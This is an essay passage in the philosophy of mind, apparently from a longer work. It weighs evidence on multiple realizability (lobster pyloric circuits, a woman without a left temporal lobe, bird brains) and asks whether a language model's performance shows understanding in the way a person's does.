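Putnam's 1967 claim about mammals and octopuses was a prediction about what biologists would find. Neuroscientists have learned a great deal about brains since then, but Carrie Figdor notes that philosophers still rely heavily on intuition and analogy to argue that existing creatures realize mental states in different ways. Some direct evidence also comes from lobsters, people with unusual brains, and birds. In each case, it is hard to decide whether a difference between two brains amounts to a different mechanism.

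### One rhythm from many circuits

The most precise evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells that controls stomach muscles in lobsters and other crustaceans. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order about every 1.5 seconds. The ganglion is far too simple to understand anything, but biologists know which of its cells connect to which, so they can investigate how much the rhythm depends on the strengths of those connections.

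Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated the circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses (the connections between neurons). They used five versions each of two of the neurons and six of the third, all of which behaved like real lobster neurons when isolated. They gave four of the synapses five possible strengths each and the other three six each, ranging from no effect to overwhelming the receiving cell. Every combination of neuron versions and synapse strengths was included, which made 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits and took several months to simulate.

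About a fifth of the circuits fired in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers took recordings from 99 lobsters and measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst. They kept only the circuits within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on every feature. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

The settings of these circuits had little in common. All 150 combinations of model neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses ranged from zero to the maximum strength. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. Even when Prinz and colleagues looked only at circuits that matched a chosen one to within 10% on all 15 features, most synapses still varied over the whole range. Still, the settings matter, since almost 98% of the combinations failed the stricter test. A circuit can have a strong synapse where another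 has a weak one if its other settings compensate.

These results come from a simulation that Prinz and colleagues call "semi-realistic". They required each circuit to produce one rhythm under one set of conditions, whereas the real ganglion produces several patterns depending on which chemicals are acting on it. They acknowledge that a broader test might rule out many of the circuits. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich compared the conclusion with their own experiments and models, and questioned whether a database of simulations is a good way to settle the matter. Real lobsters do vary, however, and earlier experimenters had measured severalfold differences between animals in the electrical properties of the same identifiable neuron.

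Even if the simulation is right, it may not be a case of multiple realization. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, complain that philosophers have been too quick to count any physical difference. They propose that two things realize the same kind in different ways only if they meet four conditions:

1. One scientific classification puts them in the same kind.
2. Another classification puts them in different kinds.
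3. The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that make them alike in the first.
4. The differences go beyond the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

Two waiter's corkscrews with handles of different colours fail the third condition, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. A slight difference in handle length does affect how they pull corks, but the corkscrews then fail the fourth condition, because corkscrews of the same type normally vary a little.

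The lobster circuits meet the third condition, since synapse strength affects the rhythm. Most of them probably fail the fourth, because differences in synapse strength seem much like differences in handle length. The best candidates for a real difference in mechanism are the working circuits in which a synapse has zero strength, because their wiring diagrams differ.

Kenneth Aizawa disagrees with Polger and Shapiro about what counts as multiple realization. In an exchange that followed their article *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, he argued that living things constantly keep a function steady while its physical basis changes. For example, the reflex that steadies our eyes when we move our heads keeps working as a child's head grows. Polger and Shapiro replied that multiple realization is supposed to prevent scientists from reducing psychology to neuroscience, and that nobody has thought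 this kind of variation does so. Their reply matters less for the charge of chauvinism, because compensating differences would refute anyone who made a particular set of synapse strengths a condition of some ability, whether or not we call those differences multiple realization.

### Language without a left temporal lobe

A woman known to researchers as EG has no left temporal lobe, probably because of a stroke before or around birth. She found out from a scan at the age of 25. In most people, language depends on a network of areas in the left temporal and frontal lobes, and adults who suffer damage there often have trouble with language. EG, however, has a graduate degree and learned Russian well enough to dream in it.

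Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues (2022), in *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas*, report that she got 90% of the items right on a vocabulary test and 99% on a grammar test. She scored 97.6 on a test for aphasia (loss of language through brain damage), on which scores below 93.8 indicate aphasia. Her verbal IQ was in the 98th percentile.

The researchers also scanned EG's brain in 2016 and 2019 while she read sentences and lists of made-up words, and compared the results with those of 145 other people. Her language network, the areas that respond more to sentences than to made-up words, was in her right hemisphere. Its frontal areas responded about as strongly as the corresponding left-hemisphere areas in the comparison group, and its temporal areas responded more strongly. Her intact left frontal lobe responded normally to hard sums but showed no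 sign of responding to language in either year. Tuckute and colleagues concluded that frontal language areas do not develop without temporal ones on the same side.

EG's case shows that a person can have excellent language without a left temporal lobe. It is much weaker evidence that she processes language differently, because her language network looks like a mirror image of the usual one. A follow-up study, *The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical inputs* (Wang, Tuckute and colleagues, 2026), found the same reversal in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, where the response to language is usually stronger on the right. EG's response leaned further to the left than those of 73 of the 74 people in the comparison group, but the layout on her dominant side was typical. The researchers also studied a 14-year-old girl who was born without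 a left hemisphere and has no linguistic or cognitive impairment. Her language network is also on the right.

Bechtel and Mundale's complaint about mismatched grain fits this case well. *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997), an earlier version of their 1999 paper, applies it to hunger. Humans and octopuses look for different foods, in different ways and under different conditions, so a finer description of hunger would give them different mental states as well as different brains. EG and her comparison group share an ability and a type of network when both are described coarsely. Their brains differ once the description separates left from right, and Bechtel and Mundale would expect a sufficiently fine description of their language to differ too.

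No such difference turned up in EG's test scores. She calls herself a "terrible speller", but many people with ordinary brains could say the same. Bechtel and Mundale say that when brains appear to differ and minds do not, it is usually because nobody has described the minds finely enough. This may often be true, but it makes their position hard to refute, since a psychologist can always look for a finer difference.

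Bechtel and Mundale's more substantial argument is about how neuroscientists work. Korbinian Brodmann, who divided the human cortex into 47 areas in the early twentieth century, drew on 55 species of mammals and gave corresponding areas the same numbers across species. Researchers still learn about human vision largely from macaques. They also average brain scans across people, which Bechtel and Mundale point out would yield nothing if everyone's brain performed the task differently. Averaging can hide exceptions, though. Tuckute and colleagues located the language areas separately in each person because the positions of those areas vary even among typical brains.

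Experiments in rewiring brains have proved equally hard to interpret. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes ferrets that could see after researchers redirected their optic nerves to the auditory cortex. These ferrets are not a clear case of one ability with two different mechanisms. They saw much less well than normal ferrets, so the ability was not quite the same, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex, so the mechanism was not entirely different.

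EG has also faced something close to chauvinism in real life. She writes that several healthcare professionals told her she should not have more than a fifth-grade vocabulary, and that they seemed disappointed, even angry, when she did not have the limitations they expected. Missing brain tissue is a reasonable ground for suspecting a language problem, but they were wrong to keep relying on it when a conversation or a vocabulary test would have given them much better evidence.

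### Birds and the limits that function imposes

In mammals, complex cognition depends on the cortex, a sheet of tissue that mostly has six layers. A bird's forebrain has no such sheet, and many of its neurons sit in large clusters. Yet Scientific American's *Bird Brains Are Far More Humanlike Than Once Thought* mentions pigeons that learned to tell Picassos from Monets, and crows at a Japanese university that leave walnuts on a crosswalk for cars to crack.

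The nidopallium caudolaterale, an area of the bird brain, has a similar function to the prefrontal cortex, which mammals use for planning and self-control. *Avian pallial circuits and cognition* (Güntürkün, 2021) describes the two as functionally equivalent but not homologous, meaning that birds and mammals did not inherit them from the same structure in a common ancestor. Songbirds and parrots also have twice as many neurons per gram as mammals in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex.

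This independent origin makes birds a better test of Putnam's bet than monkeys are. Sungsu Kim makes this point against Bechtel and Mundale in *Testing Multiple Realizability*. Brodmann's 55 species all inherited their cortex from early mammals, so their similarities may reflect only their ancestry. When two groups of animals evolve an ability separately, finding different mechanisms is evidence for multiple realization, while finding the same mechanism may mean there are few ways to produce the ability.

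Comparisons of birds and mammals give some support both for and against multiple realization. Güntürkün writes that both groups evolved executive processes "by similar neurobiological means". *Intelligence on Earth Evolved Independently at Least Twice*, an article on more recent work, quotes the researcher Zaremba, whose team traced how the bird forebrain develops: "You can build the same circuits from different cell types." The similarity between the circuits counts against multiple realization. Birds may well still realize some abilities differently from mammals at the level of cells, although researchers disagree about how many cell types the two groups inherited from a common ancestor.

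*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) gives a reason to expect such resemblances. Functionalists often imagine replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs, and suppose that the person would carry on as before. Cao objects that neurons do much more than fire or stay silent. They respond to nitric oxide, which spreads through the surrounding tissue, and they interact with neighbouring cells called astrocytes. Some molecules that help supply their energy, such as ATP, also act as signals. A perfect substitute would need to do all this at the right speed, and few materials could, because each further requirement rules out more candidates.

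If Cao is right, it's no surprise that birds and mammals arrived at similar circuits from different starting points. But the bird case shows that these constraints leave some freedom, since they evidently do not require a layered cortex. The case cannot show whether a thinking creature needs neurons, because birds and mammals both inherited neurons, along with much of their chemistry, from common ancestors. Kim's objection therefore applies again.

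Cao's conclusion is awkward for anyone who uses functionalism to make the charge of chauvinism. If mental states are defined by what they do, and only something very like a brain can do it, then functionalism excludes most of the imagined minds that made it attractive. Cao accepts the label "chauvinistic functionalist". The argument also excludes Block's lookup-table machine, because such a device could not have the organization of a mind under the laws of nature.

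The argument is about the whole range of mental states that an animal has in ordinary life. Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about different mechanisms for very specific capacities under restricted conditions, and cites artificial models of perception as relatively successful examples. Understanding addition looks like one of these narrow capacities, but understanding a friend's grief probably doesn't, so the argument has more force there. Cao also warns that a person's ability to speak, write or point to the answer to a problem shows only that the answer can take different forms, not that there are different ways of working it out.

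### Why mechanisms still matter to psychology

Philosophers have often also concluded from multiple realizability that psychologists can ignore the brain. The argument goes back to Jerry Fodor, who held in 1974 that if a mental state can have many physical bases, no law of physics or biology will pick out exactly the cases that a psychological law covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Zenon Pylyshyn. A man in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9, then 1. We can predict that he will dial another 1 because we know what he saw and what he intends. Nerves and muscles could carry out each step in countless ways, and a list of them would miss the generalisation.

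Pylyshyn's example is a good reason to have psychological explanations as well as neural ones, but it gives psychologists no reason to stop studying brains. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, distinguish two claims that are easily confused. Multiple realizability supports ontological autonomy, the claim that psychological kinds are not identical to physical kinds. It does not follow that psychology has methodological autonomy, meaning that psychologists can and should study the mind without studying what realizes it.

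They illustrate the difference with chess, which people can play with wooden pieces, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand. Someone who already knows the rules learns nothing about strategy from what the pawns are made of. But if a spectator is trying to work out the rules by watching, the matching size and shape of the wooden pieces in the front row are a useful clue that they all move in the same way. The clue is useful even though coconuts might not provide it. Psychologists are in the spectator's position because they don't already know the rules of the mind.

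Bechtel and Mundale describe a real example from the study of vision. In the early 1980s, Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin used studies of brain damage in monkeys to distinguish two visual pathways, one for what an object is and one for where it is. Bechtel and Mundale doubt that anyone would have proposed this division from behaviour alone. The division proved too simple, since later work on the macaque identified 32 visual areas with many connections between the pathways, but it still changed how psychologists divided up the task of seeing.

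McGrath and Russin think that Bechtel and Mundale make Fodor's mistake in reverse. Bechtel and Mundale argue roughly that neuroscience would be of little use to psychology if mental states were multiply realized, and that since it is useful, mental states are not multiply realized. But neuroscience could be useful in either case. Temperature, for example, has a different physical basis in a gas, in a solid and in a vacuum, which contains no molecules, and physicists learned a great deal by studying each. Jaegwon Kim concluded that scientists can explain a mental state by its mechanism within one type of creature, even if the explanation doesn't apply to others.

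The same reasoning applies to judgments about understanding. If there are several ways to understand fractions, a teacher who discovers how one pupil does them still learns something about what that pupil will get right. But multiple realizability rules out the assumption that anyone who does them differently has failed to understand.

### Actual and imagined minds

The chauvinism objection requires only that different mechanisms *could* produce the same understanding. Some philosophers think this possibility needs no evidence. Polger and Shapiro quote Richard Fumerton, who says all we had to do was "watch enough episodes of Star Trek". Polger and Shapiro reply that evidence bears even on what is possible, and conclude that the case for widespread multiple realization is much weaker than most philosophers suppose.

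Actual organisms do count against criteria that name a particular piece of anatomy. EG is a decisive counterexample to any criterion that requires a left temporal lobe. Anyone who grants that crows understand something about cars and walnuts cannot also require a layered cortex. The lobster circuits give a reason not to require exact connection strengths, though only by analogy, since a stomach rhythm is not a mental ability. All these requirements belong to the specific reading of mechanism-based criteria, and few defenders of such criteria would want to be so specific about anatomy.

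The same cases are much weaker evidence against criteria that require a certain kind of algorithm or circuit. EG's language network resembles other people's, and bird circuits resemble those of mammals. These similarities don't establish that the algorithms are the same. A brain scan shows which areas respond and how strongly, and nobody has worked out step by step how EG understands a sentence or how a crow solves a problem.

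Block's Martians would be better counterexamples because he simply stipulated that they process information differently from us. He did not have to explain how, and Cao's argument gives some reason to doubt that anything so different could have every human ability. But the lack of clear examples among animals is only weak evidence against such minds. All known animals share ancestors and have cells with much the same chemistry, so their mechanisms might be similar even if many other designs would work. Artificial neural networks do not share that ancestry, and researchers can compare their mechanisms in far more detail.

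## How people are credited with understanding without a look inside

A teacher decides whether a pupil understands fractions by marking her work and talking to her. A judge asks a six-year-old questions to find out whether the child understands what it means to tell the truth. Friends can tell whether we have understood their news from what we say next. None of these people examines a brain, and for most of history they would have learned little from doing so.

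Critics of mechanism-based criteria ask why a machine that answers as well as a person should have to pass an inspection of its internal workings before it is credited with understanding. If everybody has to be inspected, no teacher has ever had good reason to think that a pupil understood anything. Those who would inspect only machines need a reason for the difference, and they can't simply reply that it's a machine, since whether that matters is the point in dispute. Nor can they say that neuroscientists have since checked our judgments about people, because nobody can yet tell from a scan whether someone understands fractions.

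### Turing's polite convention

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gave the objection its best-known form in a reply to the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In a lecture the year before, Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, not by the chance fall of symbols. Turing answered that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, nobody can be sure that another person thinks, and two people could each believe that only they do. He wrote that, instead of arguing over this continually, "it is usual to have the polite convention that everyone thinks".

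Convention is a weak basis for crediting each other with thought, because if we did so only out of politeness, we could refuse to do the same for machines without ignoring any evidence. But Turing also described some evidence. He pointed out that examiners already use something like his test, an oral examination, to discover whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined one about a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one.

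Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine as an "easy contrivance" if it could keep answering well in a sustained oral examination. He took that phrase to cover devices such as a machine with a recording of someone reading a sonnet and a switch to turn it on now and then. Turing seems to have granted that the recording would not count as understanding, however good the reading was. His point was that the examination would expose it without the examiner having to open the machine.

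### Starting from what a chatbot does

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a much bolder conclusion, that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They begin with what anyone can observe. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells them that it is Paris. When told that it has credited a book to the wrong philosopher, it admits the mistake and corrects itself. They argue that anyone who accepts these observations must credit ChatGPT with a whole mind, because mental states are connected. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and therefore has beliefs about it. Answering is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals.

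Much therefore depends on the first observation. Cappelen and Dever defend it by arguing that people are extremely good at detecting minds. They say we hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a person for a thing, and if pressed they would put our reliability at "well over 99%". ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, is an obvious counterexample, but they reply that it fooled people only briefly, if at all. In one transcript, a vice-president who did not know he was typing to a program lost patience after four of its sentences.

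Cappelen and Dever argue that it would be odd to demand a look inside people or aliens before crediting them with understanding. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we have Mandarin speakers talk to her. We do not first settle what a language is, which linguists still disagree about. If aliens landed and told us jokes in English, it would be cruel and silly to dissect them before agreeing that they spoke it. Similarly, a biologist finds some frogs first and then works out what makes them frogs. Cappelen and Dever think that philosophers of AI usually work in the opposite order, starting from a theory of understanding and then checking whether a language model fits it.

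Cappelen and Dever deny that they are functionalists of any kind. They treat conversation as strong evidence of understanding and make no claim about what understanding consists in. Block's lookup table and his crowd with radios therefore don't refute their position, since these examples show at most that something could converse well without having a mind. That possibility doesn't weaken the evidence, just as the bare possibility that Jones is innocent doesn't make us less suspicious when we find him standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. To weaken the evidence, a sceptic would have to name a feature that people have and the lookup machine lacks, show that nothing can have a mind without it, and show that language models lack it too. Someone who argues from mechanisms is trying to do this, so Cappelen and Dever have not ruled such arguments out, but have only placed the burden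 of proof on the sceptic.

Their figure of 99% is of limited help because it concerns whether something has a mind at all. Teachers and examiners take it for granted that a pupil has a mind and want to know something narrower, such as whether she understands fractions. People make many more mistakes about that, as Benny's teacher did. We might be quite sure that the aliens spoke English and still want to examine them before letting them practise medicine. People also learned to make these judgements about one another, dogs and household objects, and may not make them equally well about language models.

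### How people tell rote from grasp

Turing thought it absurd to settle what "thinking" means by a Gallup poll. Psychologists have since done something similar for "understanding", and their results are useful because the objection appeals to how people ordinarily credit others with understanding.

Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015), in *Depth and deference*, ran four online experiments to test whether people distinguish knowing why something happened from understanding why, as the philosopher Duncan Pritchard does. They started from Pritchard's example of a house that burns down because of faulty wiring. The owner tells his young son the cause. If a teacher asks the boy why his house burned down, he can give the right answer, so he seems to know why. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could cause a fire, and Pritchard thinks he doesn't understand why the house burned down.

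In the first experiment, participants read about Richard, who has learned that general relativity explains some oddities in Mercury's orbit but cannot answer any follow-up questions about it. They were more willing to agree that Richard "knows why" the orbit is odd than that he "understands why". When the story said that Richard had never made the connection, he got low ratings for both. The second experiment followed a student called Edward as he learned why the dinosaurs died out. On Monday he has never heard that an asteroid was involved. By Tuesday he can say that an asteroid caused the extinction, but nothing more. Later he learns that debris blocked the sunlight and stopped plants from growing, and finally he can also explain why other asteroids caused no extinctions. Ratings of his knowledge and his understanding both rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top, but understanding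 was rated lower than knowledge at every stage after the first.

The other two experiments tested what people use the word for. Participants read about eight characters who each make an "X" appear on a computer screen by accident. One had learned almost nothing about computers, and another had learned more about the relevant hardware and software than anyone else. Participants rated how well each character knew and understood why the X had appeared, and whether the character would be a good person to consult. When the problem was how to make an X appear, the knowledge and understanding ratings predicted the consultation ratings equally well, with correlations of about 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match). When it was a technical problem with a computer, understanding was the better predictor, at 0.735 against 0.678 for knowledge. The gap was wider in the fourth experiment, at 0.72 against 0.62,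 and participants also expected the characters who understood more to be better at fixing the computer themselves. Wilkenfeld and colleagues conclude that we say people understand something partly to identify whom to rely on for related problems.

The differences are modest, and the researchers had to exclude almost as many people (349) as they kept (353), for example for failing the reading questions. Still, the pattern is the same across three subject areas. It fits the view of a critic who thinks understanding is a matter of ability, since participants seem to care about how someone would cope with the next question. But the characters with a deeper grasp could always answer more questions too. No participant had to compare two people who gave the same answers but arrived at them differently, so the experiments don't show whether people would think that mattered.

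The stories also told participants outright what Richard could and could not explain, whereas examiners have to find out, mostly by setting new problems and asking for reasons. The pupil who has only memorised the addition table fails on 47 + 85. A candidate who has memorised that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs probably hasn't memorised why dust in the air is worse for plants than cloud. A determined candidate can memorise the standard reasons too, so a good examiner asks something nobody would have prepared for, such as Turing's question about the winter's day.

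All this is still performance, but the examiner picks these questions because the candidate might have learned the earlier answers by heart. Other exam rules deal more directly with how the answers are produced. Invigilators check who the candidates are and take away their phones, and many mathematics papers give marks for the working as well as for the result. So we credit people with understanding based on answers given under conditions that make some bad ways of producing them unlikely, rather than on the answers alone.

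### What the practice assumes about the inside

Someone who reads the time off a station clock assumes it has a mechanism without ever seeing it. People who credit others with understanding, as teachers do, may likewise be assuming something about what an inspection would find. If they are, the critic's appeal to everyday practice could count against the critic, because applying a mechanism-based criterion would only check what teachers have always assumed.

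Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that when we explain people by their beliefs and desires, which philosophers call folk psychology, we assume that beliefs are separate states, each with its own content and effects. Henry, for example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying, but we assume that there is a fact about which one he used, and that the other may have played no part.

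Ramsey and colleagues built small neural networks that stored sentences such as "Dogs have fur" across all their connections. One network correctly accepted "Cats have legs", which it hadn't been taught. But no part of the network held any one sentence, so they argue that it makes no sense to ask which stored sentence produced an answer. If human memory works like this, they conclude, beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, never existed. They don't claim that human memory does work like this, and they concede that their argument would be in serious trouble if such networks turned out to encode sentences separately in some way that is hard to see.

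Terence Horgan and George Graham took the opposite side in a 1991 paper defending what they called southern fundamentalism. They held that people have beliefs whether or not scientists ever find inner states that match them. Horgan and Woodward had already argued that Stich and another critic, Churchland, demanded far too close a fit between folk psychology and lower-level sciences.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, reaches a similar conclusion while conceding more to Ramsey and colleagues. She accepts that beliefs are inner causes of behaviour and that we can gain or lose them more or less one at a time, but denies that each belief therefore has to be a separate piece of the machinery. She argues that a state spread over a whole network can still cause things, and compares it to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists say that this gene causes the disease,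 and it plays a distinct role in their theory, even though the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. She also cites a simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, from which one can delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network. On Egan's view, folk psychology implies that something inside us causes what we do, but scientists have to find out how.

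An invented case helps separate these views. Tom gives excellent answers in an oral examination on photosynthesis, and the examiner passes him. The next day she learns that someone had leaked her questions and that Tom was reading from a hidden script. She will surely say that he never showed any understanding of photosynthesis, and may well add that he has none. Her judgment changes because she has learned where his answers came from, though the answers themselves are the same.

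This gives Ramsey and colleagues part of what they want. The examiner had assumed something about what caused Tom's answers, and she treats it as a matter of fact. Tom might even know the subject well and have used the script because he was nervous, in which case his knowledge, like Clouseau's belief about the train, played no part in his answers. But she assumed only that the answers came from Tom's own grasp of the subject, not that his brain stores it in any particular way. Suppose Tom had no script, coped with every new question she could think of, and then took part in a study which found that his knowledge of photosynthesis is spread across his cortex, with no separate state for any one fact. It's hard to believe that the university would take back his degree. On this point Egan, Horgan and Graham seem to be right.

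The script gives the examiner good reason to change her mind about Tom, because it covers only the leaked questions and she now expects him to do badly on any others. If she examines him again without it and he does well, she will pass him. Her reason does not depend on how understanding is defined, so the script does not settle whether understanding consists in a mechanism or in an ability. A script whose discovery changed none of her predictions would have to cover everything she could ever ask, as Block's lookup table does.

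The case does show that we already let facts about how someone produced an answer overturn our judgment that they understand. For example, no one thinks it is a double standard to search an exam candidate who keeps glancing at his lap.

### Patients who respond only on a scan

Doctors do sometimes look at a brain to find out whether a person understands. After a severe brain injury, some patients do nothing when asked to move a hand or look at an object, and their families and doctors may conclude that they don't understand. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 353 adults, some in this state and others with milder impairments, at six centres in several countries. Trained staff first tested each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. Within a week, the patients heard instructions such as "imagine playing tennis"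 or "open and close your hand" while researchers recorded their brain activity. They used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, or EEG, which picks up electrical activity through the scalp. About a third of the patients had both. The bedside testers did not know the results of the recordings.

At the bedside, 241 of the patients showed no response to commands, but 60 of them (25%) responded on a scan or EEG. A statement from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, cites the researchers as saying that such patients "understand language, remember instructions and can sustain attention". The researchers credit these people with understanding on the basis of brain activity, because their behaviour had given no sign of it.

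The 25% figure needs some care because the centres used different tasks and methods of analysis, and their results ranged from 2% to 45%. Scans and EEG agreed poorly, and a patient counted as responsive if either detected a response. But the researchers set their statistical thresholds to avoid false positives, and the patients had to keep up a task for minutes at a time. Some of the 60 patients counted as responsive may be false positives, but it is unlikely that all of them are.

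The other 112 patients could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, yet only 43 of them (38%) responded on a scan or EEG. Nobody concluded that the remaining 69 had failed to understand. Bodien and colleagues attribute the missing responses mostly to the test, which probably demands more memory and concentration than moving a hand does, and which even some healthy volunteers had failed. They still treat the bedside examination as the reference standard. So doctors in this setting use brain findings as evidence of understanding. A positive finding can support crediting a patient with understanding when behaviour does not, but a negative finding does not overrule behaviour that shows understanding. A defender of a constitutive requirement could say that the 69 patients do have the right mechanism and the scan missed it, which may well be true, but the only reason to believe it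 is that these patients did what they were asked to do.

Cappelen and Dever allow that there may be creatures whose knowledge we could discover only by combining philosophical analysis with MRI scans, but they think "we aren't such creatures". Some people come close to being such creatures after a severe brain injury. Cappelen and Dever also hold that mechanistic interpretability can't help us discover the mental states of language models. Whether or not they are right about language models, examining a person's brain can help us discover that person's mental states.

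They could reply that the scanner only gives these patients another way to answer, and this is a strong reply. A patient who imagines playing tennis when told to is following an instruction, as she would be if she moved her hand. The researchers were looking for that response, and did not check whether she had the right kind of language network. To know that their methods could detect the response, they had to test them first on healthy volunteers, whose understanding nobody doubted. These cases therefore differ considerably from tracing a circuit in a language model. A language model can also answer without such help, and people look inside it to find out whether its answers are as good evidence of understanding as the same answers from a person.

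## Whether the same performance is weaker evidence in a language model

Defenders of mechanism-based criteria can answer the complaint that people are credited with understanding without being inspected. They can judge people and language models by the same standard, which is how likely each would be to perform as well without understanding. They can add that this is much more likely for a model, so the same performance is weaker evidence of understanding. Similarly, a wet lawn is weaker evidence of rain if the owner has a sprinkler, because the grass is more likely to get wet without rain.

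On this reply, inspection makes up for weak evidence from performance. If testers could strengthen that evidence, they would have less need to look inside. The reply therefore doesn't support a permanent rule that machines need an inspection and people don't. It also works only if people and models differ in a way that makes the same performance weaker evidence in a model.

### What an exam takes for granted

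A teacher can learn a lot about a pupil from ten questions because pupils go wrong in fairly few ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables (the middle line should have seven). Every haiku this person writes will be wrong in the same way, so one or two questions can expose the mistake.

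They also put the point formally. Take all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that labels each piece as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. People hold only some of the interpretations that are logically possible, and the set they hold is *F*ₕ. A keystone set *S* is a smallest collection of pieces for which the following is true:

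if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A person who answers the keystone questions about a concept correctly will also answer every other question about it correctly. The same is true of a model only if all its possible misreadings are ones that people might have too. Otherwise, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding.

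Real exams fall short of this ideal, as Benny's success shows, but his teacher could have discovered his wrong rules by asking a few more questions. Experienced teachers also learn which wrong rules pupils tend to invent, whereas nobody has comparable experience with language models.

Exams also rely on the limits of human memory. A medical student cannot memorise every published question, so a good mark on an unseen paper usually means that the student worked something out. A model's training text may have included the same question, or a very similar one, with its answer. Beckmann and Queloz add that the architecture and training of language models put little limit on how many separate mechanisms a model can acquire. A model can often keep memorised answers alongside a general method, whereas a pupil's limited memory makes it necessary to learn the method.

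### Machines that learn from human answers

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, imagine an alien that steps out of a spaceship and greets us, and a robot that rolls out of a factory and does the same. They argue that we should assume by default that the alien is conscious, because it would be strange luck if humans were almost the only sophisticated creatures in the universe with consciousness. They would not extend this assumption to a robot designed to imitate people, even if it behaved as impressively as the alien.

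One argument that the same performance is weaker evidence in a language model uses an analogy with mimicry in nature. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and predators learn to avoid their wing pattern. On the standard account, viceroy butterflies evolved a similar pattern because it deters the same predators. The pattern is a reliable sign of poison in a monarch, but a viceroy's pattern is best explained by its resemblance to the monarch's and the effect of that resemblance on predators. The pattern alone is therefore no reason to expect poison in a viceroy. A viceroy might also be toxic, but finding that out takes further evidence.

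Schwitzgebel and Pober apply this to ChatGPT. A person who says that Sacramento is the capital of California almost certainly knows that it is. They argue that ChatGPT produces the same sentence because people have written sentences like it and a human reader will take it as meaningful. In pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, the model is scored only on how well its predictions match what people wrote. If people had written something different, the model would answer differently, even if Sacramento were still the capital.

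This objection to crediting chatbots with minds is better than the ones Cappelen and Dever dismissed. It is like learning that Jones, their suspect with the knife, is on a stage. He could still be guilty, but the scene now has an ordinary explanation in which nobody has killed anyone. The objection also explains why we might accept the English of Cappelen and Dever's joking aliens as evidence of minds and still hesitate over a chatbot's.

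The argument is about consciousness, but its structure carries over directly to understanding, and the Sacramento example is already about knowledge. A tester can do more about the problem in the case of understanding, however. Whatever a robot says about its feelings, people have said something similar, and no further answer will settle whether it feels anything. But a system shows understanding by solving new problems, and to imitate a good mathematician on a problem that nobody has solved, it has to find the solution. Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that a demanding enough audience could force a mimic to acquire what it imitates, and they give linguistic understanding as an example. They also point out that today's models are no longer pure mimics, because later stages of training reward them for correct answers and successful actions. They think mimicry is still the main reason for the models'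 fluency, though.

Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch warned in 2023 against being too quick to attribute sentience, the capacity to feel, to systems designed to mimic human responses. A system that has learned from people's descriptions of their pains and pleasures can produce the signs of feeling that a tester looks for, whether or not it feels anything. This is known as the gaming problem. Tests of understanding face a similar problem, like exams whose questions have leaked, because a model's training text includes many past papers, sample answers and explanations of why the answers are right. Setting new questions helps when testing for understanding. It helps much less with sentience, because the tester has no answer key and the model can still base its answer to a new question about pain on what people say.

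### Sound methods and shortcuts in one model

Even a model that has learned a sound method may not use it when it answers. Beckmann and Queloz base their "motley mix" argument on evidence that language models run general circuits, memorised text and shallow shortcuts in parallel, with little central control. To add 36 and 59, for example, a version of Claude 3.5 combined one mechanism that estimated the total at roughly 92 with others that worked out its last digit, and arrived at 95. The small network that keeps a record of the Othello board seems to rely on that record less towards the end of a game, perhaps because rules of thumb that take less computation are good enough by then.

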